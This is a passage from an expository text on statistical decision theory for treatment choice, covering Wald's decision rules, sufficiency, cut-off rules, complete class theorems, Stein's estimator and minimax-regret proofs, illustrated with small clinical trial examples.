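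Letting the planner stop early adds many rules. In the two-patient trial, the planner can choose at the start to keep, adopt or recruit a patient, and has the same three options after seeing the first result. This raises the number of deterministic rules from 16 to 38. In a trial of up to ten patients, the number rises from 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ to about 3 × 10⁴⁰⁴. If both treatments had unknown success rates, the planner could also choose which one to give to each trial patient, and a trial of at most two patients would have 202 rules.

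With a prior, the problem still splits into separate comparisons, but the planner has to work backwards from the last possible observation. Three comparisons are enough to find the best of the 38 rules. Suppose the prior is uniform and each trial patient has a cost c, measured in the same units as welfare. If the first patient recovers, adopting the new treatment immediately gives an expected welfare of 2/3, the treatment's expected success rate. Recruiting a second patient gives 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5, which is also 2/3, before subtracting c. If the first patient doesn't recover, a second patient again adds nothing. The planner should therefore never recruit a second patient, and should recruit the first only if c is below 1/12.

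The planner has to consider the whole future in each comparison. If the trial could include a third patient, recruiting the second might be worthwhile after all, because two further results that both contradict the first would change the decision. The planner would then continue beyond the first patient if c were below 0.0125, although a planner who looked only one patient ahead would stop.

Coleman gives the general form of this reasoning for a choice between two fully specified hypotheses. Let b be the current probability of hypothesis 0, L₀ the loss from wrongly accepting it, L₁ the loss from wrongly accepting hypothesis 1, and c the cost of another observation. The smallest expected loss from this point on, J(b), satisfies

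J(b) = min{(1 − b)L₀, bL₁, c + E[J(b′)]}

where b′ is the probability after the next observation. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of the best plan in terms of its value one step later. The solution has two cut-offs. The planner accepts hypothesis 0 if b is high enough, accepts hypothesis 1 if b is low enough, and keeps sampling in between.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, had characterised the best rule under very general assumptions about the observations and the cost of sampling. They gave explicit solutions for the case where there are two actions, sampling is random and every observation costs the same.

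Under worst-case criteria, the parts of a rule must again be chosen jointly, but some of these larger problems have simple solutions. *How to sample and when to stop sampling* (Adusumilli 2022, revised 2025) studies the choice between two treatments with unknown average outcomes. The planner chooses which treatment to try next, when to stop, and which treatment to use afterwards. The minimax-regret solution divides the observations in proportion to the standard deviations of the outcomes, so a treatment with twice the other's standard deviation gets two-thirds of them. Sampling stops when the difference in observed averages, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold that depends on the cost of sampling and the standard deviations. The planner then picks the treatment with the higher observed average.

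Adusumilli proved that adjusting the division of patients after every result does not reduce the planner's maximum regret. Stopping early does help, because under the least favourable prior it needs about 40 per cent fewer observations on average than a fixed sample size to achieve the same regret, excluding sampling costs. These results hold in a mathematical limit where information arrives continuously, and approximately in ordinary experiments where each observation costs little compared with the benefit of choosing well.

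A problem with only two stages also has a simple solution. In *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), a planner sees a pilot study's results and can decide immediately or pay for a follow-up. The minimax-regret rule is to wait for the follow-up if the pilot estimate falls within an interval whose width depends on the follow-up's cost, and otherwise to act on the pilot.

### Is generality to blame?

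Robbins expected Wald's book to have a great "liberating effect on statistical theory", though he thought it would be too abstract for most statisticians. Wald had proved that a statistician can discard many rules without loss, but Robbins noted that even the smallest set left over is usually too large to hand to an experimenter. The minimax principle was the obvious way to narrow the set further, and Robbins suspected that minimax solutions would be of little interest.

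Wolfowitz reached a similar view in 1952, in an assessment of his late collaborator Wald's work that Owhadi and Scovel quote. He considered the theory of decision functions Wald's greatest achievement, but warned that a statistician who wanted to apply the 1950 book to a specific problem was "likely to be disappointed". Nobody had a satisfactory general method for finding minimax solutions. Except in the simplest cases, statisticians also could not examine the risk functions of some representative rules and choose among them. Wolfowitz was more hopeful about what computers and some reasonable compromises might achieve.

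Both men were describing what was known at the time, and much has changed since. In 2000, Brown thought that the general theory of which rules to discard had proved far less useful than its developers might have expected, but that Wald's way of judging procedures, by how they would perform in each state, was thriving throughout statistics.

Manski attributes much of the difficulty to the generality of Wald's definition, which allows every function from data to actions. This is only partly right, because a Bayes planner faces the same set of rules and benefits from having all of them available. That freedom lets the planner split the problem into a separate choice of action for each possible dataset. Manski also observes that the theory lost momentum by the 1970s, except for the branch in which people update a prior and act on the posterior. That branch does not require searching over whole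 rules, though he also suggests that statisticians had become less interested in decisions.

The diagnosis fits the worst-case criteria better, because under them each additional data set adds another action that the planner has to choose jointly with all the others. But the size of the set of rules is only one source of difficulty. Manski's own calculation for studies without randomised treatment compared just two rules and still had to cover hundreds of thousands of states.

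He suggests searching among relatively simple rules when the full problem is too hard to solve. This can work for any criterion if there are few enough of them to score, like the twelve cut-off rules for ten patients. But it doesn't reduce the number of states, and the planner still needs to know how much better a rule outside the simple class could have done.

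## Removing rules that cannot help

For some small classes of rules, a planner can prove that no rule outside the class would do better. Duanmu and Roy (2016) give the standard terms in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. A class is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every state. It is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside. A planner can search only an essentially complete class without getting a worse result under the Bayes, maximin or minimax-regret criterion.

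### Counting recoveries

The planner can start by summarising the data. A summary is sufficient if, once its value is known, the remaining details have the same distribution in every state. Suppose each of ten patients recovers independently with probability p. Each record with n recoveries has probability pⁿ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁿ, so all records with the same n are equally likely, whatever p is. The number of recoveries is therefore sufficient.

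The count is enough because a planner who has lost the full record and remembers only the count can still match the expected welfare of any rule for full records. The planner draws one of the records with that count at random and applies the rule to it. In every state, the drawn record has the same distribution as the lost one, so expected welfare is the same too. Bahadur (1954), in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions*, showed that sufficient summaries are enough under quite general conditions, including in trials that can stop early. Bahadur (1955), in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, added the converse that, under certain conditions on the decision problem, the rules based on a summary are essentially complete only if the summary is sufficient.

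With ten patients there are eleven possible counts, which leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 of the 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ deterministic rules. This reduction depends on the sampling distributions the planner wrote down. If five patients came from each of two hospitals with different unknown success rates, the planner would need both counts, which have 36 possible combinations and so allow about 69 billion deterministic rules. The full record is also worth keeping to check the model. If the first five patients recover and the last five don't, the planner has reason to doubt that p was the same throughout, but couldn't see this from the count alone.

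Keeping only a sufficient statistic is sure to do no harm only if the planner may randomise, because the argument relies on drawing a record at random. After a single recovery in the two-patient trial, the made-up record shows the first patient recovering half the time, so the count-based equivalent of following the first patient has to toss a fair coin. Without the coin, the lowest maximum regret for a count-based rule is about 0.110 instead of 0.0625.

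The coin still helps with ten patients. Adopting after six or more recoveries has a maximum regret of about 0.038. Tossing a coin after exactly five recoveries reduces this to about 0.027. A planner without a coin could get the same expected welfare as the coin rule in every state by ignoring the tenth patient and following the majority of the first nine.

### Two ways to randomise

The planner can randomize after seeing the data, by giving each possible data set a probability of adoption, or before the trial, by picking a deterministic rule at random and then following it. In the two-patient trial, tossing a coin after a single recovery is equivalent to tossing one beforehand to choose between the cautious and lenient rules. Either way, the planner always adopts after two recoveries, never after none, and half the time after one.

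The two methods are equivalent when there are finitely many data sets and actions. Suppose a planner wants to adopt with probability 0.2 after five recoveries and 0.7 after six. Before the trial, the planner can draw a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and adopt if u is below the probability for the count that occurs. A draw of 0.5, for example, commits the planner to keeping after five recoveries and adopting after six. Conversely, if the planner draws a deterministic rule at random, the probability of adopting after a given count is the total probability of the rules under which the planner adopts after that count.

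Randomising after seeing the data makes calculation easier. A rule for ten patients then takes eleven probabilities, one for each possible number of recoveries, whereas a lottery over deterministic rules may need a probability for each of 2,048 rules. If welfare is the share of patients who recover, a planner who can split the future population gets the same expected welfare from giving 70 per cent of patients the new treatment as from adopting it for everyone with probability 0.7.

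Some problems don't require randomisation. A Bayes planner never gains from randomising, because every data set has at least one best action. In estimation with squared-error loss, the statistician can replace a random estimate with its average without increasing the expected loss. If the truth is 0.7, tossing a fair coin to choose between the estimates 0.4 and 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.05, while always estimating 0.5 has a loss of 0.04. Duanmu and Roy prove that this holds more generally for convex losses, where the loss from an average action is never more than the average of the losses.

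Continuous data can also replace the coin flip. If a trial measures blood pressure very precisely, the last decimal place is close to random, so a rule can use it in place of a coin. For problems with finitely many states, a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz shows that deterministic rules are enough if no single data set has positive probability in any state. *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) extends it to very general sets of actions and loss functions. But Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, call the resulting rules "unattractive and unnatural" in the problems they study, because a slightly better trial result could switch the decision from adopting the new treatment to keeping the old one.

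### Cut-off rules

Many of the 2,048 rules based on the count are still perverse, such as adopting after three recoveries but not after seven. Switching those two actions, so that the planner adopts after seven and keeps after three, gives a rule that dominates the old one. If p is 0.6, seven recoveries have probability 0.215 and three have probability 0.042, so the planner now adopts more often, which is right. If p is 0.4, these probabilities are swapped and the planner adopts less often, which is also right. If p is 0.5, the two counts are equally likely and the switch makes no difference.

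Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved a general result of this kind. Their main condition is that the data reduce to one number, and that a higher number always favours a higher value of the unknown. For recoveries, this means that for any two values of p, the probability of n recoveries under the higher value divided by the probability under the lower one must rise with n. The condition holds for counts of recoveries, averages of normally distributed measurements with known spread, and Poisson counts of events. The planner can then consider only rules that choose "keep" below some cut-off and "adopt" above it, and randomise only at the cut-off.

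There are twelve deterministic cut-off rules for ten patients, from "always adopt" to "never adopt". These twelve are not essentially complete unless randomised cut-offs are added. For example, a rule that adopts only after exactly five recoveries adopts with probability 252/1,024 at p = 0.5. Any rule that dominates it must adopt with the same probability at p = 0.5, and none of the twelve does. The planner can match that probability by adopting after seven or more recoveries, and after exactly six with probability 76/210, or about 0.36. This randomised cut-off rule dominates the exactly-five rule. A single number can describe any randomised cut-off rule, and this one can be written as 6.64.

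Besides well-behaved data, the result requires that adopting be the better action above some value of p and the worse one below it. If both treatments had unknown success rates, a state would be a pair of numbers, and there would be no single scale for ordering the data.

*Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data* (Manski and Tetenov, 2007) studies a trial like the running example. When welfare is the share of patients who recover, the cut-off rules are exactly the admissible ones, provided that p cannot be exactly 0 or 1. Without that condition, a cut-off rule can be inadmissible. For example, if a planner believes that p is either 0.3 or 1, a single failure proves that p is 0.3. The planner should then never adopt after nine recoveries out of ten, so the cut-off rule "adopt after at least nine" is inadmissible. This problem does not arise in the running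 example, where the state space also includes all the values between 0 and 1.

Cut-off rules can also fail for a planner who is very averse to bad outcomes and can split the population. Suppose the planner values a success rate x at −1/x², the old treatment cures half of patients, the new treatment's success rate p is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the trial has one patient. Adopting the new treatment for everyone if that patient recovers, and for no one otherwise, has an expected welfare of −13.6 in the bad state and −1.51 in the good one. Giving it to 30 per cent of people after a failure and 90 per cent after a recovery has an expected welfare of −11.3 and −1.48, which is better in both states. Manski and Tetenov prove that even such a planner can ignore rules under which more recoveries would lead to fewer people getting the new treatment. If the planner is less averse and values a success rate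 by its logarithm, the cut-off rules remain complete and the minimax-regret rule barely changes.

### Symmetry

Relabelling a problem sometimes leaves it unchanged. In the trial, this happens when we swap "recovers" with "does not recover", p with 1 − p, and "keep" with "adopt". Because the old treatment cures exactly half of patients, the regret from each mistake stays the same. The swap turns the cautious rule into the lenient rule, so the two rules have the same maximum regret.

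Under minimax regret, a planner can toss a coin between any rule and its mirror image. In each state, the mixture's regret is the average of the two rules' regrets, so its maximum regret is no higher than the original rule's. The planner can therefore consider only rules that are their own mirror images. With ten patients, the probability of adopting after three recoveries must then be one minus the probability after seven, and the probability after five must be one half. This leaves five numbers to choose instead of eleven. The cut-off result then narrows the choice to a single rule, which is to adopt if more than five patients recover, not adopt if fewer than five do, and toss a fair coin if exactly five do.

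| Reduction for ten patients | Main condition | Deterministic rules left | Numbers that describe a randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1,024 |
| Use only the count | Patients recover independently with the same p | 2,048 | 11 |
| Use a cut-off | A higher count favours a higher p, and adopting is better only above some p | 12 | 1 |
| Require symmetry | The criterion treats mirror-image states alike | 0 | 0 |

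Symmetry is a weaker justification than the other two because it does not show that one rule dominates another. The cautious rule is admissible, and a planner whose prior favours low values of p has good reason to prefer it. Maximin planners also can't use this symmetry, because the swap preserves regret but not welfare. It would turn the maximin rule, "never adopt", into "always adopt". If the old treatment cured 60 per cent of patients, the symmetry would disappear.

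Other relabellings apply to more problems. When both treatments have unknown success rates and equal numbers of trial patients, the planner can swap the treatments' names. Symmetry also reduces the work of searching for the rule by computer.

### Admissible rules and priors

The reductions so far depend on special features of the trial, but Wald's complete class theorem applies much more widely. If there are finitely many states, data sets and actions, and the planner may randomise, then every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

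The proof is easiest to follow with two states. Let p be either 0.25 or 0.75 in the two-patient trial, and plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its regrets in the two states. The four deterministic cut-off rules give these points:

| Rule | Regret at p = 0.25 | Regret at p = 0.75 | Prior probabilities of p = 0.75 for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.1 |
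| Cautious | 0.0156 | 0.1094 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lenient | 0.1094 | 0.0156 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Always adopt | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 to 1 |

If the planner chooses between two rules by tossing a coin, the resulting point lies on the straight line between the two rules' points. The points of all randomised rules therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points. Here the set is a hexagon. Lower regret is better, so the admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge, which runs through the four points in the table. Following the first patient gives the point (0.0625, 0.0625), halfway between the points for the cautious and lenient rules.

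Now take any admissible rule, with regrets (a, b). A rule that dominated it would have a point below it, to its left, or both. The quarter-plane of such points contains no rule's point, because the rule is admissible. The hexagon and the quarter-plane are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through (a, b) separates them. This is called a supporting line. The quarter-plane extends without limit to the left and downwards, so the line can't slope upwards. We can therefore write it as

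(1 − π)x + πy = constant,

where x and y are the regrets in the two states and π is between 0 and 1. Every rule's point lies on the line or above it, so no rule has a smaller value of (1 − π)x + πy than the one we started with. But this expression is the average regret under a prior that gives p = 0.75 the probability π. Minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, since the best attainable welfare in each state doesn't depend on the rule. The admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule for π. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line, and the argument is otherwise the same.

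Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state positive probability, because any rule that dominated it would have a higher average under that prior. A Bayes rule may be inadmissible if its prior gives some states zero probability. Suppose the states are p = 0 and p = 0.75, and the prior puts all its probability on p = 0. Adopting after exactly one recovery but not after two is then a Bayes rule, because there are no recoveries when p = 0. But adopting after either one or two recoveries dominates it.

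With two states, the theorem makes the search much easier. A planner with ten patients can vary one number, π, from 0 to 1 and find a best rule at each value, instead of choosing 1,024 probabilities of adoption.

By the theorem, even a planner who rejects priors ends up acting as if they had one. This is a limited argument for the Bayes criterion, because the implied prior need not resemble anyone's beliefs. For the minimax-regret rule, the implied prior is split evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 when the trial has two patients, and between about 0.38 and 0.62 when it has ten. Real beliefs about a drug would not depend on the size of the trial.

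### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, an admissible rule need not be a Bayes rule. Suppose X is a single measurement of an unknown quantity that could be any number. The measurement error is normal with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Using X itself as the estimate is admissible, but no prior makes it a Bayes rule. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the best estimate is KX/(K + 1). If K is 99, this is 0.99X, with an average loss of 0.99, compared with 1 for X. The difference in average loss shrinks as K grows but never reaches zero.

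Duanmu and Roy survey several weaker versions of the theorem that cover such cases. Under some conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules, as X is here. Under stricter conditions, every admissible rule is "generalised Bayes", meaning that it comes from applying the usual formula to a prior with infinite total weight, such as one spread evenly over the whole number line. Both of these larger classes can include inadmissible rules.

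Duanmu and Roy restore a closer link by allowing priors that use infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. A rule is extended admissible, a weaker property than admissible, if no other rule beats it by some fixed margin in every state. They prove that a rule with finite risk is extended admissible exactly when its average loss, under one of these unusual priors, is within an infinitely small amount of the best possible.

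The two-patient trial doesn't need this machinery, even though p can take infinitely many values. Its state space is a closed interval and expected welfare changes smoothly with p. Duanmu and Roy show that in problems of this kind, every admissible rule is Bayes under an ordinary prior.

### Stein's result

It can be hard to notice that a familiar rule is inadmissible, as in the earlier problem of estimating three quantities from one noisy measurement of each. More generally, there are k quantities, the measurement errors are independent and normal with variance 1, and the loss is the same squared error. The usual estimate is the list of measurements, which is the sample mean if each measurement is the average of a sample. Its risk is k in every state. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that another estimator dominates it whenever k is at least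 three.

Stein's alternative multiplied all the measurements by 1 − a/(‖X‖² + b), where ‖X‖² is the sum of their squares. As Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) explain, this dominates the usual estimate if a is small enough and b is large enough. James and Stein sharpened the result in 1961 with the estimator

(1 − (k − 2)/‖X‖²)X,

the one that Manski and Tetenov simulated for three quantities. Its risk is k − (k − 2)² times the expected value of 1/‖X‖². If all the true values are zero, that expected value is 1/(k − 2), so the risk is k − (k − 2) = 2. Fourdrinier (2018), in *Shrinkage Estimation*, points out that this is 2 for every k from three upwards. With ten quantities, the risk falls from 10 to 2, and with a hundred, from 100 to 2. Far from zero the gain almost vanishes. If k is 10 and the squares of the true values add up to 1,000, the risk is about 9.94.

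Part of the reason is that errors make the vector of measurements, X, too long on average. The expected value of ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared true values plus k, and pulling the measurements towards zero corrects for this. The improvement is in the total loss, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse. A statistician who cares about each quantity separately, for example because each belongs to a different patient, may reasonably keep the original measurements.

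The example also shows that knowing a rule is inadmissible can be of little help. James and Stein's estimator is inadmissible too, because a version that stops at zero instead of overshooting it does better in every state. The customary estimate already had the smallest possible maximum risk, so a search by Wald's minimax criterion could have ended with it. To study such questions, Stein developed an unbiased way to estimate a rule's risk from the data, and Brown describes how statisticians later built it into wavelet methods for recovering curves from noisy data.

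### Why so many rules remain

The complete class theorem often helps less than one might hope, partly because it gives no way to choose among the rules it leaves. In the ten-patient trial, it leaves even "never adopt" and "always adopt."

Searching over priors can also be harder than searching over rules. If the planner allows 101 values of p, specifying a prior takes 100 numbers, while specifying a randomised rule based on the count from ten patients takes eleven. On Litvin and Manski's grid of 161,051 states, a prior takes 161,050 numbers. It is also hard to tell whether a complicated rule, such as one that fits a statistical model and acts on the result, is a Bayes rule for any of these priors.

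Sometimes no rule can be removed. In the earlier trial that admits only patients under 65, half of future patients are older and have an unknown cure rate q. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, adopting is right if q is high enough and wrong if q is low enough. If two rules adopt at different rates at some p, the one that adopts more often does worse when q is low, and the other does worse when q is high, so neither dominates. If they adopt equally often at every p, neither does better anywhere. Every rule is therefore admissible, including one that adopts only if none of the young patients recovers.

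Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for a large class of problems in which the data are estimates with normally distributed errors. Their proof requires only a range of possible data distributions, however narrow, for which either action could be right. In the trial, suppose the planner knows that q is between 0.3 and 0.7, so that the right action is in doubt only when p is also in that range. A dominating rule must then adopt exactly as often as the rule it dominates for every p in the range. Each rule's probability of adopting is a polynomial in p, and two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the two rules must adopt equally often for every p.

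The result can fail if errors are limited in size. In one of their examples, the planner has a single estimate that is never off by more than 1, and the true benefit of adopting is within 1 of the quantity being estimated. An estimate above 2 then proves that adopting is right, and one below −2 proves that it is wrong. A planner who always tosses a coin could do better by adopting in the first case, not adopting in the second, and tossing the coin otherwise.

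Montiel Olea and colleagues find it "quite surprising" that admissibility rules out no rules in these problems, since it rules out everything except cut-off rules in the simplest problems without such gaps in the data. They also find it encouraging that each of the unusual rules other researchers have proposed must do comparatively well in some states. But to recommend one of them, a planner has to choose a criterion such as minimax regret and find the best rule under it.

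## Finding the best rule by proof

For some problems, a planner can calculate the best rule under a worst-case criterion and prove that no other rule beats it. The method comes from game theory and starts from a guess that can be hard to find but is easy to check.

### A game against nature

Wald treated the choice of a rule as a game. The planner picks a rule, and an imagined opponent, called nature, picks the state. Neither sees the other's choice. The planner loses an amount equal to the rule's risk in that state, and nature gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. A planner who ranks rules by their risk in their worst state gets the same ranking by supposing that an opponent will pick that state, so the planner doesn't have to believe that the world is hostile.

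The same game covers both worst-case criteria. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, the planner's loss in each state is an amount that depends only on the state, minus the rule's expected welfare there. That amount is zero under maximin and the highest welfare attainable in that state under minimax regret.

Both players may randomise. Nature does so by drawing the state from a probability distribution, called a prior. The least favourable prior is nature's best strategy.

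Suppose the planner has to announce the rule first. In the two-patient trial, nature can then cause a regret of at least 0.0625. If nature had to announce p first, the planner would pick the better treatment and have no regret. But if nature announces only a prior and then draws p from it, the planner can do no better than the Bayes rule for that prior, which will sometimes be wrong. Writing r(c, s) for the regret of rule c(·) in state s, the minimax theorem is

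min over c(·) of max over s of r(c, s) = max over π of min over c(·) of ∫ r(c, s) dπ(s)

The planner moves first on the left side, and nature moves first on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because moving second is never a disadvantage. The theorem states that the two sides are equal, so nature loses nothing by revealing a well-chosen prior. Von Neumann proved the equality in 1928 for games in which each player randomises over finitely many options.

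The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. A player who must reveal a strategy first will almost certainly lose, even if the strategy is a lottery, because the opponent can name a number that the lottery almost never exceeds.

### When a best rule exists

A planner may also have no rule that minimizes maximum regret. For example, if the planner can choose any positive whole number n and the loss is 1/n, a larger number always gives a smaller loss.

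This can't happen in the two-patient trial. A randomised rule there is a list of four probabilities, and its regret in each state varies continuously with them. Some rule therefore makes the largest regret across states as small as possible. This argument works for any list of states, which suggests that an existence theorem doesn't need some of the conditions Wald first imposed on states.

In 1949, Wald dropped the condition that the loss be continuous. He also dropped compactness for discrete data, such as counts. For continuous data, he replaced compactness with separability, which requires a sequence of distributions that comes arbitrarily close to every distribution in the set. Bell curves with a known spread and an unknown centre satisfy this, because the curves centred on fractions form such a sequence. He also dropped one other condition on the distributions and one on the available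 decision functions. To prove that minimax rules exist under these weaker conditions, he first had to extend the theory of zero-sum games.

A minimax rule can exist without a least favourable prior. In the earlier problem with one normal measurement X of an unknown quantity, using X as the estimate has a risk of 1 in every state. Under a normal prior with variance K, the lowest possible average loss is K/(K + 1). Every rule's maximum risk is at least K/(K + 1) for every K, so it is at least 1. The estimate X is therefore minimax, but the proof needs a sequence of priors rather than just one.

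### Guess a prior, then check it

An existence theorem doesn't identify the best rule. To find it, researchers usually take three steps, which *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) calls "guess-and-verify":

1. Guess a prior π*.
2. Find a Bayes rule c* for that prior.
3. Compare the maximum regret of c* over all states with its average regret under π*. If they are equal, c* has the smallest possible maximum regret and π* is least favourable.

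The check is enough because any other rule c has a maximum regret at least as large as that of c*. The maximum regret of c is at least its average regret under π*, because an average can't exceed the maximum. That average is at least the average regret of c* under π*, because c* is a Bayes rule for π*. By step 3, the average regret of c* equals its maximum regret.

Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, states the check as a requirement that the planner's rule and nature's prior form a Nash equilibrium of the game, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. If c* is the only Bayes rule for π*, it is also the only minimax-regret rule, because any other rule with the same maximum regret would have average regret under π* no higher than that of c*, and so would also be a Bayes rule. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with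 Partial Identification* (2024) uses this fact in its proofs.

A failed guess is still useful, because the lowest average regret under any prior is a lower limit on every rule's maximum regret. With a uniform prior in the two-patient trial, a planner who knew p would average 0.625 and the Bayes rule averages 0.583. The difference is about 0.042, so no rule can have a maximum regret below that.

The check also suggests where to look for the prior. The average can equal the maximum only if the prior puts all its weight on states where the regret of c* is highest. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* describes the trade-off in those states. The treatments must differ enough for a mistake to matter, but the more they differ, the more easily the planner can use the data to tell them apart.

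### The proof for the two-patient trial

The trial is symmetric around p = 0.5, so a natural guess is a prior that gives equal weight to two values of p at the same distance from 0.5. For any such pair, the data favour the higher value after two recoveries and the lower value after none. After one recovery, the two values remain equally likely and either action is best. Following the first patient is therefore a Bayes rule, with these results:

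| Values of p, half the weight on each | Welfare lost by a mistake | Probability of a mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The middle row gives the highest average. The maximum regret of following the first patient, over all values of p, is also 0.0625, so the check succeeds. No rule, randomised or not, has a lower maximum regret.

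The third step is essential here because the cautious rule is also a Bayes rule for the middle prior. That rule fails the check, since its maximum regret is 0.110.

The best rule can ignore the second patient, so a trial with one patient would have the same smallest maximum regret. A third patient reduces it to about 0.044 if the planner follows the majority, and a fourth again adds nothing. Stoye finds the same pattern in trials of two unknown treatments, where "learning only occurs with every other sample point". The pattern comes from the criterion of minimizing maximum regret. For a planner who maximizes average welfare under the prior density 2p, the second patient raises the best average welfare from 0.667 to 0.683.

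The pattern also depends on the old treatment curing exactly half of patients. Suppose it cures 60 per cent, and the trial has one patient. The least favourable prior puts weight 3/4 on p = 0.3 and 1/4 on p = 0.9. Under this prior, the planner should keep the old treatment if the patient doesn't recover, and either choice is equally good if the patient does. Adopting the new treatment with probability 5/6 after a recovery gives a regret of 0.075 at both values and less everywhere else, so this rule passes the check. Adopting it after every recovery would raise the maximum regret to 0.09.

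With two patients, the planner can find the best rule without guessing a prior. Karlin and Rubin's result means the planner needs to check only the cut-off rules. As the planner adopts more readily, the largest regret from wrongly adopting rises and the largest regret from wrongly keeping falls. The best rule makes the two equal. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* attributes this shortcut to a 2012 paper by Aleksey Tetenov. The planner should adopt after two recoveries, and with probability of about 0.23 after one. Maximum regret is then about 0.057, so the second patient does help.

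### Estimating a success rate

The same method solves a standard estimation problem. Out of n patients, x recover, and the statistician wants to estimate the success rate p with a small squared error. Regret equals risk here, as in other estimation problems with squared-error loss.

The guess this time is a prior with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹, for some positive a still to be chosen. This is the uniform prior if a is 1, and a larger a concentrates the prior around one half. The Bayes estimate is the average of p after seeing the data:

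(x + a)/(n + 2a)

It is the success rate the statistician would calculate after adding 2a imaginary patients, half of whom recovered. Its risk is its variance plus the square of its average error:

[np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²]/(n + 2a)²

Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), this equals

[a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p)]/(n + 2a)²

The term containing p disappears if 4a² = n, so the statistician should choose a = √n/2. The estimate becomes

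(x + √n/2)/(n + √n)

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) whatever p is. A constant risk has the same average and maximum, so the check succeeds at once. Manski cites work on prediction by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann from 1950 as an early exact solution to a minimax-regret problem.

With 25 patients, the minimax estimate has a risk of 1/144, or about 0.0069. The risk of the sample mean x/n is p(1 − p)/25, which peaks at 0.01 when p = 0.5. The minimax estimate has the better worst case, but the sample mean has lower risk if p is below about 0.22 or above about 0.78. At p = 0.1, the sample mean's risk is 0.0036.

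Savage's earlier example with a sample of 100,000 used this same estimate. The prior shows the estimate's weakness. Unlike real beliefs, it concentrates more tightly around one half as the planned sample grows, with a standard deviation of about 0.20 for 25 patients and 0.05 for 10,000.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* recommends examining a minimax rule like this after the data arrive. The rule's action is a best one under the updated least favourable prior, except for data sets with zero probability under that prior. If the action looks wrong, the planner can ask whether that prior is a reasonable one to use. Suppose none of 25 patients suffers a side effect. The minimax estimate of its rate is 2.5/30, or about 8 per cent. A doctor who knows that such side effects are rare has good reason to reject that estimate, even though the proof that the rule is minimax is correct.

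### Two unknown treatments

In most trials, neither success rate is known. Schlag's *ELEVEN* (2006) solved this problem for outcomes that can take any value from 0 to 1. Its title is the number of tests needed to keep the maximum regret within 5 per cent of the range of outcomes. Stoye's formula for the same problem gives a maximum regret of about 0.054 with nine or ten patients and 0.0495 with eleven.

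Schlag's method turns every outcome into a success or a failure. A patient with a quality-of-life score of 0.7, for example, counts as a success with probability 0.7. This leaves the average outcome of each treatment unchanged, so a guarantee proved for successes and failures also holds for the original outcomes. No rule can have a better guarantee, because the original outcomes might already have been only successes and failures. But the method discards information, and two planners with the same data may reach different decisions by chance.

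*Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) derives exact rules for several trial designs. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews these results and many later ones. In one design, each patient has an equal chance of getting either treatment. The planner gives the new treatment a point for each of its successes and each failure of the old one, and gives the old treatment a point for every other result. The planner then adopts the treatment with more points, tossing a coin if they tie.

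When both groups are the same size, this is the empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial. The two rules can disagree when the group sizes differ. Suppose chance assigns two patients to the new treatment and eight to the old one. Both patients on the new treatment recover, and so do seven of the eight on the old one. The new treatment has the higher success rate, but the planner keeps the old one because it gets seven points and the new one gets three.

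This follows from the least favourable prior, under which the two success rates always lie at equal distances on either side of one half. Under this prior, seven recoveries on the old treatment are strong evidence that it is better. A planner who thinks both treatments might be very good would not treat those recoveries as strong evidence.

The guarantee also depends on how the trial assigns patients. Suppose all eleven patients get the new treatment by design, and the planner still counts points. If the new treatment cures 75 per cent of patients and the old one cures everyone, the planner adopts the new one about 97 per cent of the time, so the regret is about 0.24. If a fair coin assigns each patient instead, all eleven are very unlikely to get the new treatment.

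When patients differ in recorded characteristics, minimax regret can make a planner ignore the trial, as Section 4's example of body weight showed. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) studies the case where the characteristic can change average outcomes by only a limited amount. Opocher reports that the best rule then sometimes combines data from different kinds of patients, which it never does without such a limit.

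### Patients the trial can't represent

Stoye's 2007 paper covers trials that represent only a known share m of future patients, for instance because the others would never volunteer. Outcomes for the others could be anything. Both treatments have unknown success rates, and the planner must use one rule for everyone.

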